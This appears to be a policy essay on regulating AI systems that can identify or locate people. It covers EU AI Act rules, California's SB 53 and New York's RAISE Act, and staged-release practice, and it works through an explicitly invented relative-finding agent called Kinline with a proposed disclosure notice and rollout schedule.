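The Commission's guidelines on the bans, which aren't binding, look beyond a system's stated purpose. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose, and should adopt technical safeguards and user controls as well as terms of use. The guidelines cover general-purpose systems, and the European Commission has confirmed that the Act's rules apply to AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a person who uses face recognition at home for private reasons is exempt, but the company that supplies it is not. A year after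 the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement.

In December 2026 the Act gained a rule based partly on capability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented. A provider violates the ban if the system is intended to produce such output. Even a provider that calls its product a photo editor violates the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not adopted reasonable and adequate safeguards.

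Legislators could write a similar test for systems that identify strangers or find where they live. It would be harder to apply, because a sexual image made without consent is nearly always harmful, while most searches for a person are not. The test would have to distinguish harmful searches from harmless ones that look the same.

The same regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people without their active involvement. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply must comply only if their designs later change significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption favors companies that launch early with a narrow use. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change much like a substantial modification, which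 can include a new intended purpose, so adding a gallery of strangers' faces might end the exemption.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American state laws aimed at the most advanced AI models barely touch surveillance. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. SB 53's full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

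Adding surveillance to the list of incidents wouldn't be enough, because both laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity and information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. An agent that unmasks an anonymous account works mostly from public pages, so a court would have to decide whether a finished profile is substantially similar to facts scattered over thirty websites.

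Both require developers to publish a model's "intended uses" and any general restrictions on use. A developer can satisfy this by listing research, coding and writing, without mentioning that the model can also find people.

| Rule | What it depends on | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation | Purpose stated at collection | In force, changes under negotiation |
| Illinois biometric law | Written consent to a stated purpose | In force |
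| AI Act bans on face scraping and live police recognition | Specific practices | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act ban on sexual images without consent | Intended purpose, or capability without safeguards | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| AI Act rules for remote biometric identification | Mainly intended purpose | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
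| RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The dates for the state laws come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert.

### Releasing a model in steps

AI developers have experimented with staged release since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a small version because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model.

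OpenAI released GPT-2 in several sizes, but anyone could download each version, and the company couldn't take it back. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then limit and record what users do, and cut off their access. A log of searches for people is itself sensitive, though, because it shows who was looking for whom.

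Microsoft applied this approach to face recognition in June 2022. According to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers had to apply before using its service to identify people, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Microsoft also stopped offering general customers the features that guessed a person's emotions, age and gender, but planned to keep using such features in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It ended general access and kept the sympathetic use, which is the opposite of the sequence in Meta's memo.

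In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A lab could split access to identification capabilities the same way, offering a general version that refuses to locate private people and another version for vetted groups that trace missing people.

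Vetting customers can't predict how they will use a tool. The police departments that searched Flock's plate records for protesters were all approved customers. A version released only to vetted customers therefore also needs limits on each search and someone outside the customer's organization who reads the logs.

### What developers could disclose and promise

A developer could start by describing the capability and its nearest harmful configuration, which is the version of the product that would harm bystanders and takes the least work to reach. The description should include what would have to change to produce that version and who could make the change.

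| Product | Nearest harmful configuration | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ring's Search Party | Searching neighbors' footage for a person | The recognition model |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | Finding every camera that saw one face | Software and company policy |
| Meta's NameTag | Naming strangers | The gallery |
| A web-search agent | Finding someone who is hiding | One sentence from the user |

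This is more informative than calling all four products dual-use, because it shows how much work separates each one from harm.

Developers could also test on behalf of bystanders, who can't test the product themselves and often don't know it exists. For an AI model, the tests should allow repeated attempts and measure how many people it can find with and without safeguards, what each success costs, and how often it names the wrong person.

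To provide people for such tests to search for, a lab could pay volunteers to hide by opening pseudonymous accounts and using them for several months. Lermen and colleagues instead used people who had already identified themselves. Organizations that help stalking victims could advise the lab on how real pursuers behave.

A company should build limits into the design wherever possible, as Google and Apple did with their contact-tracing system, because it usually notices a breach of its usage policy only after the user has the answer. It should also disclose whether it could lift each limit on its own or would need new hardware or someone else's consent.

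Finally, a developer could announce in advance the conditions that would justify widening access and those that would make it withdraw the product. When OpenAI staged GPT-2, it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but named no test that the model had to pass. Published conditions let outsiders tell a planned expansion from function creep, and make it harder for managers to lower the standard when the launch date is near. But breaking such a promise may have few legal consequences. The RAISE Act lets New York seek penalties from large developers that violate their own safety frameworks, but it defines those frameworks as plans for catastrophic risks, so a promise about surveillance might not count.

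### An invented agent that finds lost relatives

Suppose a company builds Kinline, an AI agent that searches the web and public records for relatives who have lost touch. All the figures for it below are invented. The company could launch it with a notice that describes only the use:

> Kinline helps families find each other again. Tell it what you remember about your relative, such as a name, a town or an old job, and it will search for you. Please use Kinline respectfully.

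This could all be true, and it would satisfy a law that requires disclosure only of intended uses. But a woman who had left a violent husband wouldn't learn from it that he could use Kinline to look for her.

A capability-first notice would be longer:

> Kinline can find where many adults live from a few facts about them. It cannot distinguish a long-lost brother from someone the person has fled. In tests without safeguards, it found the homes of 118 of 200 volunteers, including 31 of 60 who had tried to hide. Each search cost about $3. Kinline therefore never gives searchers an address or confirms that it has found anyone. It sends the person a message, and they decide whether to answer. We could remove this limit with a software update, but we will not do so without six months' public notice. Anyone can block searches for themselves, free and without an account.

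The message system is the main safeguard. The Red Cross and the Salvation Army trace relatives in a similar way and pass on contact details only with the found person's consent. The searcher should get the same reply whether Kinline found nobody or the person chose not to answer, because a pursuer who learned that someone had declined would know that person is alive and reachable. Kinline should also delete the address after sending the message, so that police or hackers can't later obtain a list of people who are hiding.

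One weakness of the block is that people must give their names to a company they have good reason to distrust. Kinline could scramble the stored names, but it would still have to recognize blocked people when they appeared in a search.

The company could release Kinline in four stages.

| Stage | Who can search | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Volunteers, for other volunteers | No message to a wrong person in 300 searches; no leaked location in 3,000 varied attacks by outside testers |
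| Charities | Trained caseworkers, up to 5,000 searches | An outside auditor finds no disclosure without consent in 500 random cases or in any complaint |
| Limited public | Adults who prove their identity, two searches a year | A year of audits; new attacks on every model update; a review by groups that help stalking victims |
| General public | The same adults, ten searches a year | Audits and attacks continue |

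The numbers in the closed test follow from a simple calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, the company needs about 3/p trials without an error. That means about 300 trials for a rate of 1 percent and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1 percent. The trials have to use different attacks, because repeating one attack 3,000 times tests only that attack.

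A trouble-free pilot is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe. Suppose one request in 500 comes from someone the relative has fled, screening stops nine in ten of those, and Kinline finds three in ten of the people it looks for. Among 5,000 searches, ten would be dangerous, one would get past the screening, and on average 0.3 people would receive a message from someone they fear. There is about a 74 percent chance that nobody would receive one. At the same rates, a million searches would reach 60 such people. Caseworkers probably attract fewer dangerous requests than a public website does, so a trouble-free charity stage would be even weaker evidence. The schedule therefore doesn't rely on an absence of complaints and also requires attacks by outside testers.

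The company should publish its conditions for withdrawal at the same time. If any searcher used Kinline to learn where someone was without that person's consent, the company would suspend searches within a day. It would then return to the previous release stage and stay there until outside testers had tried and failed to repeat the leak.

Some changes shouldn't appear on the schedule. Giving out addresses, searching by face or opening the system to police would each make Kinline a different product with a new nearest harmful configuration. Before making any of them, the company would have to publish a new notice and start again with a closed test.

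### Objections and replies

Disclosure may guide people who want to misuse the system. A stalker who reads that Kinline found 31 of 60 people in hiding learns that such a search is worth trying, perhaps with a model that has no safeguards. The company can reduce this risk by publishing success rates without the methods. SB 53 is a useful precedent. It lets developers redact their reports to protect public safety if they keep the full version for five years and, as far as safety concerns allow, describe and justify what they removed.

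Secrecy also tends not to last, because users soon try things that a launch announcement leaves out, as they did with o3 and holiday photographs. The objection is strongest for an ability that nobody outside the lab has noticed. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and wait for a repair, and a lab could similarly warn victims' organizations before it publishes. However, the warning would not allow an equivalent repair, because nobody can recall ten years of forum posts.

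Candid firms may suffer for it, because journalists will quote the worst sentence in the notice, plaintiffs will cite it, and competitors with vaguer notices will look safer. Savova's point about documentation gives lawyers another reason to advise silence. A company could reply that naming a use to prohibit it doesn't make that use an intended purpose, and a regulator could confirm this in guidance. Requiring the same disclosures from every large developer would be more reliable, because candor would no longer distinguish one company from another. Lawmakers could also protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for statements about catastrophic risk made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

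Delaying release harms people who need the tool. If a general release would reunite 200 families a month, 18 months of earlier stages could prevent or delay up to 3,600 reunions, minus those the charities and early users achieve. Some relatives will die in the meantime. Kinline's message system also has a drawback, because some people will mistake a genuine message for a scam.

However, the losses on the two sides aren't equally reversible. Most families who wait can still meet later, whereas a person whose pursuer has found her may have to move again. The company can limit the harm from waiting by giving the charities the most urgent cases, such as those involving very old relatives, and by setting a date for each decision. Without a deadline, a cautious manager could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

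Rivals may release the capability anyway, as happened with the early copy of GPT-2. Wen and Li found that freely downloadable models were among the best at naming interviewees, and people-search websites already sell many Americans' addresses for a few dollars. If a pursuer can easily go elsewhere, Kinline's restraint protects few people and mostly inconveniences families. This objection is strongest where addresses are already for sale and weaker for people whom those websites don't list, since finding them takes the kind of search that Kinline makes easy. The effect of one company's restraint also depends on its size, because a popular assistant with hundreds of millions of users gives the ability to people who would never install a specialized tool.

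A sympathetic pilot group can make a capability seem normal. This was the worry about Meta's plan to start at a conference for the blind, and it applies equally to Kinline's charities. By the general release, the public may have seen two years of family reunions, and critics will seem to be arguing against the families. OpenAI's early access to GPT-4V for blind users shows that a company can still withhold a risky ability after a sympathetic pilot, but one case can't establish how often this happens.

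The company could promise not to use reunions from the charity stage in its advertising, and publish the pilot's failures alongside its successes. It could also pay people who have been stalked to take part in the closed test, so that the first users include some of the people most at risk.

None of this fully resolves the conflict. The charities are the right place to start because their clients need Kinline most and their caseworkers are least likely to abuse it, but caseworkers who don't abuse it will also learn the least about how others would.
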